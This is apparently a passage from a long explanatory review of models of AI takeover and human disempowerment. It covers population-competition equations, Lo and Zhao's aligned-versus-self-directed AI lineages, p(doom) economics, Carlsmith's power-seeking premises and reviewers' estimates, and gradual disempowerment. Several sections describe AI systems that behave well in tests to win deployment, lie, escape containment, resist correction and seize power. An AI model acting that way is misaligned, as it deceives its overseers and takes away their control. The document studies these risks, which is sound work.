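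People need food and drinkable water, while AI systems need chips and a great deal of electricity. Both need energy and land, and the coefficient a depends on how large and how important that overlap is. It could be close to zero if data centres ran on desert sunlight that nobody else wanted, and much higher if they displaced farms. The principle of competitive exclusion does not determine which case applies.

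### How people could die without violence

The Lotka–Volterra equations do not explain how a loss of resources would reduce the number of people, but one possibility is through prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) identify two main ways in which technologies that replace workers affect inequality: innovators earn a surplus, and prices change for factors of production such as labour and land. In the 2018 version, they speculate about how to save humanity from the "Malthusian destiny" that superhuman intelligence might bring.

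Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until it reaches the limit of the food supply, which keeps most people with barely enough to stay alive. Machines could play the role of the growing population in this argument. Their operators need land, energy and raw materials, and will keep buying them as long as another machine earns more than it costs. Suppose someone earns $30 a day, and food and shelter cost $10. If machine operators bid up prices until the same food and shelter cost $40, that person can no longer afford to live, even though nobody has attacked them or cut their wages.

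People who owned farmland or power stations would grow richer as prices rose, so average human income could increase while people who had only their labour to sell went hungry. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, under plausible conditions, governments could use taxes to compensate those who would otherwise lose from new technology. Machines might then use most of the world's energy without anyone starving. In this account, resource acquisition leads to death only if nobody compensates the losers, so forecasting deaths would require forecasting tax policy as well as machine capabilities.

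### AI that depends on human help

The Lotka–Volterra equations model AI as if it reproduced on its own. At present, AI multiplies because people pay to train and run it, which might give an advantage to systems that benefit people. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when this would be true.

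Their unit is the AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. The size of the AI population is therefore measured in computing power. Instances that behave alike, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. An instance's "offspring" are the instances that carry its lineage into the next cycle.

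An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate itself. These terms describe behaviour and do not require an AI system to have intentions. Each lineage has an aligned share f, the proportion of its instances that are aligned.

Self-directed behaviour normally produces more offspring. Aligned behaviour can still survive because the instances of a lineage share software, hardware and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Such a shared failure happens with probability p in each AI generation. Humans then restore some of the instances, choosing an aligned one with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. Humans restore only aligned instances at s = 1 and do not discriminate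 at s = 0.5. A lineage may also be able to restore some of its own instances. The ratio q is its own restoration capacity divided by the capacity that humans offer, so a higher q means more autonomy.

Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can wipe out the gains from many good ones. If targeting is perfect and a lineage cannot restore itself, a fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shared failure. A lineage that mixes both behaviours grows more slowly in ordinary times but survives. Aligned behaviour thus works like insurance, with c as the premium. When humans offer restoration but no other reward, the share with the highest long-run growth is

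f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)q/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The term containing 1 − s subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the term containing q subtracts the protection the lineage provides for itself.

Suppose that the chance of a shared failure is 2% and aligned behaviour uses 10% of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting and no autonomy, selection favours an aligned share of 20%. If targeting accuracy falls to 92%, the share falls to about 11%. If the lineage also gains a restoration capacity 5% as large as that of humans, the share falls to about 5%, and if that capacity is 10% as large, the share is zero. Dependence on humans therefore doesn't guarantee that a lineage will treat them well, because the lineage must also gain more help by benefiting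 humans than by ignoring them.

Both autonomy and targeting can change over time. A lineage could use resources to restore itself instead of serving humans, and once this gives more protection for the same resources, selection abruptly stops favouring aligned behaviour. Growth can have a similar effect without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human help spread over more instances gives each of them less. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, and people who never check may still benefit. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as a heritable human trait, and show that selection eliminates it when everyone shares the benefits equally. This is one of the less convincing parts of the model, because governments can pay inspectors out of taxes whether or not inspectors have more children. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses may depend on more complex institutions.

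### Enough alignment to persist, too little for humans to survive

Lo and Zhao then add a rule for the human population:

human growth rate = γ + Λ × (f × β₊ − (1 − f) × β₋)

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, which they take to be positive. The benefit from aligned activity is β₊, and the harm from self-directed activity is β₋. The exposure Λ measures how strongly AI affects humans, and it rises with the amount of AI per person towards a limit, Λ∞, which may be infinite. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, exposure approaches that limit, and human numbers keep growing only if the aligned share exceeds

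f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ∞) / (β₊ + β₋)

Some alignment persists if f* is above zero, but humans survive only if f* is above f_req, which is a stricter condition whenever f_req is positive.

This example keeps the earlier illustration's 2% chance of failure, 10% cost and 5% autonomy, and puts no limit on exposure. If aligned activity does nine times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm, which seems generous, then f_req is 10%. Some alignment persists if targeting accuracy is above about 89%, but humans survive only if it is above about 96%. At 92%, AI systems still provide some services to a human population that is dying out, so evidence that AI systems do useful things for people would not show that people are safe.

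In this model, AI is less dangerous if it cannot restore itself at all. As the human population declines, so does its capacity to restore AI after failures. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm to humans, so the human population cannot fall to zero. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share is 20%, below the 32% that humans need, and the two populations collapse and recover in turn. Humans would suffer repeated catastrophes but would not go extinct.

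When AI is more autonomous, whether humans survive can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures with the same starting populations and parameters. Early failures slowed AI's growth and gave humans time to become numerous enough for aligned behaviour to be advantageous. The aligned share reached the level needed for human survival within ten human generations in 52% of the sequences, so even an assessor who knew every parameter exactly would be uncertain whether humans would survive.

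The outcome may also take a very long time to appear. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after human restrictions on the replication of self-directed systems had ended. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation in all three cases. The long-run shares were only 20%, 38% and 48%, and the median time to approach these levels was between 12 and 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years. In the 20% case, humans needed an aligned share of 33% to survive. An assessment that stopped at 2100 could miss the eventual human extinction in that case, because the AI population could still be mostly aligned at that point.

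Lo and Zhao also tested combinations of parameters from ranges of possible values, assuming no autonomy. The aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of combinations, and in 99.7% when they made four of the ranges more favourable. They warn that these figures describe combinations of assumed numbers and are not probabilities of coexistence. If humans add 20% in ordinary times to the normal resources of the instances they choose to reward, the 2.4% rises to 36.4%. When the extra reward for aligned behaviour makes up for what a lineage loses by behaving that way, full alignment is the lineage's best strategy even if failures are rare.

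The insurance argument depends on instances acting independently. If all the copies in a lineage act together, the lineage cannot mix the two behaviours, selection favours either full alignment or none, and aligned behaviour becomes harder to sustain. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one model running under the same instructions might well act together.

### How long humans survive after a takeover

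Lo and Zhao's model can lead to extinction but does not give a date for it. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, presents a model centred on the timing of extinction. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They define an AI takeover as a situation in which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer intervene. A takeover could be peaceful, since people might hand over decisions to save money or keep up with competitors, but Growiec and Prettner expect it to be irreversible.

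The takeover happens at time zero. The hazard m(t) is the rate at which extinction threatens at time t, given that humans have survived until then. The survival function M(t) is the probability that humans are still alive at time t, and it follows from the hazard:

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

Expected survival time is the area under the curve of M(t). With a constant hazard of 1% a year, for example, humans have a 37% chance of surviving for a century, and their expected survival time is 100 years.

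The shape of the curve depends on the type of failure. If the AI system's goals leave out human survival, Growiec and Prettner set M(t) to zero from the start. If its goals cover most of what people need but omit something vital, such as fresh water, M(t) stays at 1 until the system finds a way to produce everything else without it, then falls to 0. The curve has the same shape if the system's goals include something that turns out to be lethal, such as a new addictive drug.

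Side effects of economic growth produce a gradual decline instead. Growiec and Prettner let the hazard rise in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, with ε as the constant of proportionality. If the economy grows at rate g and consumption starts at the minimum people need, expected survival time is √(π / (2εg)). With an illustrative ε of 0.001, this is about 177 years if the economy grows by 5% a year and about 72 years if it grows by 30%. In another scenario, the AI system stops working, and people have to rebuild an economy they no longer understand. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether people would succeed.

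Growiec and Prettner mention in a footnote that expected survival time can be infinite even if extinction is certain. Their example is M(t) = 1/t. This would give probabilities above 1 for t below 1, so suppose that humans are certain to survive the first year and that M(t) = 1/t from then on. The probability of surviving for T years is 1/T, which falls towards zero as T increases, so humans are certain to die out eventually. Expected survival time up to year T is

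1 + ∫₁ᵀ (1/t) dt = 1 + ln T

which grows without limit. Each doubling of the period adds another 0.69 years to the expected time, and there is no last doubling.

If humanity's chance of surviving for t years is 1/t, its expected survival time is infinite, but it has only a 50% chance of surviving for two years and a 1% chance of surviving for a century. The average is infinite because of tiny chances of surviving for an extremely long time. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, expected survival time is only 1,000 years, but the chance of surviving for a century is 90%. Someone who cared about expected survival time would choose the first case, while someone who cared about people alive today would choose the constant hazard. Asking whether humanity eventually goes extinct would not distinguish the two cases, because extinction is certain in both.

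### What risk would be acceptable?

Growiec and Prettner do not try to forecast extinction. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. They write the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that goals which were right at first cannot adapt when circumstances change. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they chose numbers that roughly reproduce well-known people's overall estimates.

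The main results compare a world without a takeover, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI raises growth to 30%. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The answer depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
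| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour put θ above 1. Their table and conclusions give the acceptable risk as 0.28%, though one passage gives 0.0028%. Welfare has an upper limit only when θ is above 1, and then no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. Changing θ from 1.5 to 1 makes the acceptable risk about 160 times as large under the same assumptions about AI. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with θ = 1.5 rejects transformative AI altogether.

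Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on making AI safe. Even with θ = 1, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction together with a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later. The case for spending more therefore depends less on θ than the case for banning the technology. However, they note that applying estimates of individual risk aversion to the survival of humanity is largely unexplored.

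Their definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment, but their welfare calculations deal only with extinction, after which welfare is zero. If people lived comfortably without control over their future, their lives would presumably still have some value, so a planner might accept a higher risk of disempowerment than of extinction.

### What goes into each model and what comes out

| Model | Assumes | Derives | Has no empirical estimate for |
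|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra equations for humans and AI | Each side reduces the other's growth | Whether humans persist, and how many | The competition coefficients and AI's capacity |
| Price competition, after Korinek and Stiglitz | Machine operators outbid people and nobody compensates the losers | Some people cannot afford subsistence | The effect of future machines on the price of necessities |
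| Lo and Zhao | Self-directed AI harms humans and aligned AI helps them | The aligned share, whether humans grow in number or die out, and how much control over AI humans keep | The rate of shared failures, targeting accuracy, autonomy, and AI's effects on human population growth |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | A takeover happens and can cause extinction | How much risk a planner should accept | The probabilities of the four steps, and the link between growth and the hazard |

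None of these models derives extinction from the properties of AI alone. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the result depends on the sign and size of a. If AI helped humans slightly, so that a was −0.2 and everything else in the first example stayed the same, humans would settle at about 115 instead of 12. In Lo and Zhao's model, setting the harm β₋ to zero removes the threat to human survival, no matter how little AI helps people.

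Only Lo and Zhao derive a loss of human influence. Growiec and Prettner assume it, as a takeover with a guessed probability. In Lo and Zhao's appendix, people either rely on AI or keep abilities that do not depend on it. Keeping those abilities puts people at a disadvantage in ordinary times but protects them when AI fails. Lo and Zhao assume that humans can restrict the replication of self-directed AI only in proportion to the share of people who stay independent. Selection favours an independent share equal to the chance of a failure divided by the disadvantage of independence. If the disadvantage is 30% and the chance of a failure in a human generation is 3%, the share is 10%. As failures become rarer, human control shrinks towards zero without anyone deciding to give it up. Lo and Zhao keep this calculation separate from their rule for human population growth, so a world in which humans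 multiplied without any say over their future would still count as coexistence in their main model.

Some of the missing numbers would be easier to obtain than others. Lo and Zhao say that no record exists of shared failures in their sense, in which every instance is destroyed and nobody restores them. An ordinary outage is much milder because the same model comes back online. Researchers could measure how much electricity or land data centres take from other users in a region. That would give a competition coefficient for one resource in one place, but it would not show how many people could live without that resource.

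## Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking to disempowerment

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, had already estimated probabilities for a chain of steps similar to Growiec and Prettner's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last three premises concern expensive damage, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and existential catastrophe. An assessor could report the probability of any of these three outcomes, and the number would differ depending on which one they chose.

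The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain from having power over humans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

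| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
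| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in "unintended and high-impact ways", say causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

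In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the premises. An earlier arrival of capable AI cannot fully explain the increase, because even if premise 1 were certain, his original figures for the other five would give only 7.9%. He had presumably become more pessimistic about at least one of those five, or about scenarios outside the argument.

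### From useful systems to lost control

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that pass their tests, since he doesn't expect anyone to deploy a system that obviously misbehaves and would therefore be of little use to them. A system with long-term objectives would have a reason to behave well in tests, because deployment would give it more influence. As an analogy, he imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, that will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Some people would employ them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose elections and business to those who didn't. As people relied on the chimpanzees more widely, some chimpanzees would find that they could get more food by taking power than by working for it.

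Such failures differ from ordinary accidents because a capable power-seeking system would work against attempts to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up.

Whether the damage grows into disempowerment depends on what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing the unintended power-seeking and stopping it. He expects weaker systems to provide "warning shots", for instance by lying to people or breaking out of contained environments, but these may not be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also better predict which attempts would fail, so visible misbehaviour might become rarer while the underlying problem remains. Some developers might recognise the danger and carry on anyway, for profit or because they expect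 a rival to do so.

However, Carlsmith also gives reasons to think that correction could work. An AI system would need money, computing power and perhaps factories, which are hard to acquire unnoticed, and people would have AI tools of their own. A frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or bans. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have mostly refrained from cloning humans. He therefore estimates a 40% chance that trillion-dollar damage would lead to disempowerment.

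### Stopping at damage, disempowerment or catastrophe

If Carlsmith had stopped at the damage threshold of a trillion dollars, he would have reported a 14% risk instead of 5%. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States, so an event of this size would be a major disaster, but the world could recover from it.

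Damage is also an imperfect measure of power. A system that shut down electricity grids while trying to steal computing time could do a trillion dollars of damage and gain no lasting power. Another could gain enormous power by selling useful services, which Carlsmith mentions as a possible main route, and cause no damage until it was too late to stop it. If premise 4 strictly required damage, the argument would not cover the second system. Carlsmith's use of the word "say" suggests that he meant the trillion dollars as an illustration of high impact, but an assessor checking the premise would need to know whether peaceful gains count.

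Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, about the same premises. They answered alone, then discussed their answers as a team and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table shows the product of the premises' probabilities up to each stopping point for Carlsmith, the superforecasters and five of the reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, Leopold Aschenbrenner, David Thorstad and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

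| Assessor | Over $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| Nanda | 14% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith | 14% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Thorstad | 0.005% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar probabilities of trillion-dollar damage, 14% and 10%. But his probability of disempowerment is about ten times theirs, and his probability of existential catastrophe is about 25 times theirs. Which of two assessors gives the higher probability can also depend on the outcome. Aschenbrenner thinks trillion-dollar damage is more likely than the engineer does, but his probability of disempowerment is less than a third of the engineer's. The engineer expects warning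 shots to prevent most serious failures but thinks a serious failure would probably end in disempowerment, whereas Aschenbrenner expects people to contain most failures even after they become serious.

Good Judgment separately asked the superforecasters how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They gave a 6% chance if AGI arrives by 2070 and a 40% chance that it arrives by then, which together imply a 2.4% risk. Their direct estimate for Carlsmith's scenario by 2070 was 1%. The longer time horizon probably accounts for part of the difference, but the questions also define the dangerous systems differently.

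### Which premises divide the reviewers

The reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). Most agreed fairly well with Carlsmith that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems. They disagreed much more about when such systems would be feasible, how hard it would be to stop them seeking power, and whether humans could recover control.

The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's. They differ most on premise 5, to which Kokotajlo gave 95% and Aschenbrenner 20%, a factor of almost five. Premise 1 contributes a factor of three, and premises 3 and 6 contribute about two each. Thorstad's estimate is low mainly because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, against Carlsmith's 40%, and premise 5 only 0.5%. He was sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent and wanted a better argument that power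 is useful for most goals.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%), which include people being able to build dangerous AI and finding it hard to make safe. They gave much lower probabilities than he did to high-impact failures (25%) and disempowerment (5%). They therefore disagree with him mostly about how well society would respond to dangerous AI.

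Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives reasons to expect that society might respond well. He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and Amazon is very powerful, yet neither has taken over the world. A misaligned AI system would likewise face rival AI systems, cyber defences and governments able to bomb its data centres. He also thinks societies are usually too cautious about new technology, and cites the suspension of a Covid-19 vaccine over very rare side effects.

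Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems would not necessarily help humans. No single human rules the world, and human institutions constantly compete, but chimpanzees still have no say in what humans do. He described a world of powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check indefinitely while humans, unable to compete with any of them, lost all influence. Aschenbrenner's examples of China and Amazon do not settle this, because both consist of and depend on people. The dispute depends on whether humans, together with the AI tools they can control, would remain competitive with the systems they can't.

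### Is it a mistake to multiply so many steps?

The objection, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, is that people give biased probabilities when a question is split into many steps, even though multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. If an assessor won't give any premise more than 90%, the combined probability is at most 53% for six premises and 35% for ten, however strong the evidence is.

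Assessors may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, regulators and companies would have ignored or mishandled several warnings, which is evidence that they would mishandle the next stage too. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, if the individual probabilities are right.

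Soares thought the argument was backwards, because survival is what requires many things to go right. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger similarly objected that a 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. It seemed to Bensinger that the catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it, and he suspected that only a faulty method could make a careful researcher so confident that it wouldn't.

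Carlsmith answered that an argument with very few premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen. In an appendix, he reduced the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave this check little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A participant in the forum discussion added that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though he could recall using at most four himself. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking through the steps usually lowers their estimates. Carlsmith also doubted that many critics would accept all his premise probabilities and reject only their product.

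The reviewers' answers give the critics some support. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. The second gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a different forecaster may be in the middle on each question, in which case the medians need not multiply to the overall median. But it does make the table of stopping points less reliable. The medians imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, while the direct estimate for catastrophe is 1%, even though in this argument a catastrophe can happen only if disempowerment does. The 0.5% is therefore probably too low as a summary of what the superforecasters believe.

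Using fewer premises can remove the distinction between outcomes. The last premise of Carlsmith's short version combines damage, disempowerment and catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in four parts and also puts disempowerment and existential catastrophe in the same part. Merging the two makes little difference if premise 6 has a 95% probability, as Carlsmith estimates. The superforecasters gave it 40%, which implies that more than half of disempowerment scenarios would not be existential catastrophes, and a merged premise would hide those scenarios.

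### What AI systems gain and what humans lose

Carlsmith's fifth premise links AI systems seeking power to humans losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) argues that this step has received too little attention, and examines it using two ideas from the philosophy of power: power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Bales uses "AI empowerment" to mean that AI systems acquire a great deal of power-to, such as money, energy or technology, which would help them pursue almost any goal.

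Bales points out that humans need not lose the power that AI systems gain, and that assuming they must confuses the two kinds of power. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, but the patients gain power-to as well. An argument that AI will disempower humans must therefore explain why AI systems would gain or use their power at humans' expense. Bales distinguishes three forms that this loss of human power could take.

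| Form of disempowerment | What happens to humans | When AI empowerment would probably cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems hold illegitimate power over them | AI systems benefit from controlling people, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | They lose the capacity to build good lives, including access to food, shelter and relationships | AI systems want so much labour or so many resources that they leave people too little |
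| Disenfranchisement | They lose influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems have large, long-term goals and control most of the resources |

Power over people is not always domination. A basketball coach decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit. On some accounts, though, being able to control people illegitimately counts as domination even if no one uses that ability. Bales thinks this mild form of domination would plausibly follow if highly capable AI ran the main military and economic systems. He focuses on cases in which the AI actually exercises control, where the argument needs more support.

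AI systems might control people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. These reasons apply only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Systems below it are too weak to control people, while systems above it can do the work better themselves and face no threat from people. This zone may not exist. Even if it does, trade might serve an AI system within it better than force, because people under attack would try to shut the system down and could ally with other AI systems.

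Competition for resources does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. An AI system could take the land and energy that people need even if it had no use for people and no fear of them. But it would need a reason to want so much. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible. Only the second has what he calls a broadly scoped goal, which could make it insatiable. Many systems with modest goals might together take as much as one insatiable system, but Bales leaves that possibility aside.

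The most radical forms of disempowerment are therefore most plausible if AI systems are far more capable than humans, have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, and succeed in acquiring resources. Bales accepts that the case for human disempowerment would be fairly strong if all three conditions held. But he considers the existing arguments for it speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. His paper gives no probabilities and leaves aside routes that do not involve AI systems seizing power, such as the world becoming too complex for people to influence.

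### Which disempowerment does premise 5 describe?

Carlsmith does not distinguish between these forms. His comparison with chimpanzees fits disenfranchisement best, since chimpanzees in a well-run reserve may live well but cannot influence human civilisation. Some of his other examples, such as attacks on food and water supplies, would involve incapacitation. Premise 5 does not require anyone to die, so neither his original estimate of 5% nor his later one of over 10% is a probability of extinction.

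Carlsmith's first four premises include several of the conditions that Bales lists. By premise 4, AI systems make plans, have objectives that people have failed to control, and are capable enough to do serious harm. Premise 5 has a single probability, 40%, that must cover the remaining conditions: whether the systems' goals are broad, whether they stay ahead of humans and human-controlled AI, whether humans can make a deal with them, and whether the loss is permanent.

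Carlsmith briefly considers a deal in which humans share power with AI systems that they cannot remove. He doubts that it would last, because systems with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to increase their power. Bales raises an opposite possibility, in which a system might control people while it needed their labour or feared their resistance, then leave them alone once it no longer did either. That would be a takeover in the ordinary sense, but it would not satisfy premise 5.

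Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is easier to defend if disenfranchisement is enough to satisfy the premise. It would look high if nearly everyone had to lose the capacity to live a decent life, because trillion-dollar damage does not show that the systems responsible have insatiable goals. Two reviewers who gave the premise the same probability might also have had different forms of disempowerment in mind, so their agreement would mean little.

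### Is disempowerment always a catastrophe?

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. He gives premise 6 a probability of 95% but says he has not thought about it very much. His main reason is that he doesn't expect intelligent systems to arrive at good values just by becoming more intelligent. A system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

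The premise concerns disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants humanity to choose this knowingly. Bales similarly says that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have more influence, but this would not mean that people should create such a world.

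Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, but two of his examples show why the answer may vary. One contrasts a cruel dictator's loss of control with a whole society's loss of democratic control. In the other, humans keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way. Humans have lost almost all influence over the broad course of civilisation, but their daily lives may be excellent. Someone who thinks the galaxy could have held vastly more good lives, and that the AI systems will create nothing of value, would call this an existential catastrophe, while someone who cares mainly about human welfare and self-government on Earth might not.

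Aschenbrenner gave premise 6 a probability of only 50%. He argued that people would fight hard to stop an AI system with terrible goals, so the systems that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximises GDP and neglects opera. He also thought that AI systems might have better values than humans do. Carlsmith rejected both points. He thought that in most cases where the first five premises held, people would have wanted to prevent the takeover but been unable to. The last two premises are hard to separate, because someone who thinks correction is easy will also expect the few successful takeovers to be fairly benign.

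The probability of premise 6 also depends on the form of disempowerment. Suppose that half of the cases in premise 5 involve incapacitation, which is a catastrophe 99% of the time, and half involve only disenfranchisement, which is a catastrophe 50% of the time. Premise 6 then has a probability of about 75%, and Carlsmith's overall result falls from 5.1% to 4.0%. Replacing only his 95% for premise 6 with the superforecasters' 40% would lower the overall result to 2.2%. Replacing only his figure for premise 5 with their 5% would lower it to 0.6%, so the disagreement about whether humans lose power changes the result more than the disagreement about how bad that would be.

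In October 2023, after seeing the superforecasters' results, Carlsmith said that he had moved a little towards their views. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on premise 6, which he saw as largely a question of philosophy and ethics.

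## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. But humanity might also lose its influence even if every AI system did roughly what its users asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen as companies, governments and audiences replace people with machines that do the same work better or more cheaply. Nobody would have to plan this, and there may be no particular day on which humans lose control.

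### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people to function, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

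Companies need workers and customers who earn wages. A government that taxes those wages gains when its citizens are productive, and a ruler with human soldiers must worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also depends on people's attention and effort to spread ideas, and a movement that ruins its followers tends to lose them. If machines did the work, generated the tax revenue, replaced soldiers and produced most of what people read, all of these reasons to look after people would weaken.

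When people lose influence over one system, they can lose it over the others too. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation, and on media that present automation as progress. If the lobbying succeeds, other companies can replace their staff, who can then no longer strike in protest. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to use one system to protect their influence over another, for example by passing laws to protect wages, but argue that this becomes harder when people are losing influence over all the systems at once.

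Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems", after which humans could no longer command resources or affect events to any meaningful degree. They count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity as a whole would have permanently lost its say over its future. This loss requires neither a seizure of power nor any killing. Deaths could follow, since institutions that don't need people might stop providing what people need to live. In Bales's terms, the outcome is disenfranchisement that may turn into incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the probability of this outcome.

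Journalists have since used the term more broadly. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* includes declines in human creativity and thinking. These might contribute to a loss of influence, but a society could keep control of its institutions even if its members became less creative or worse at thinking.

### Growing richer while losing influence

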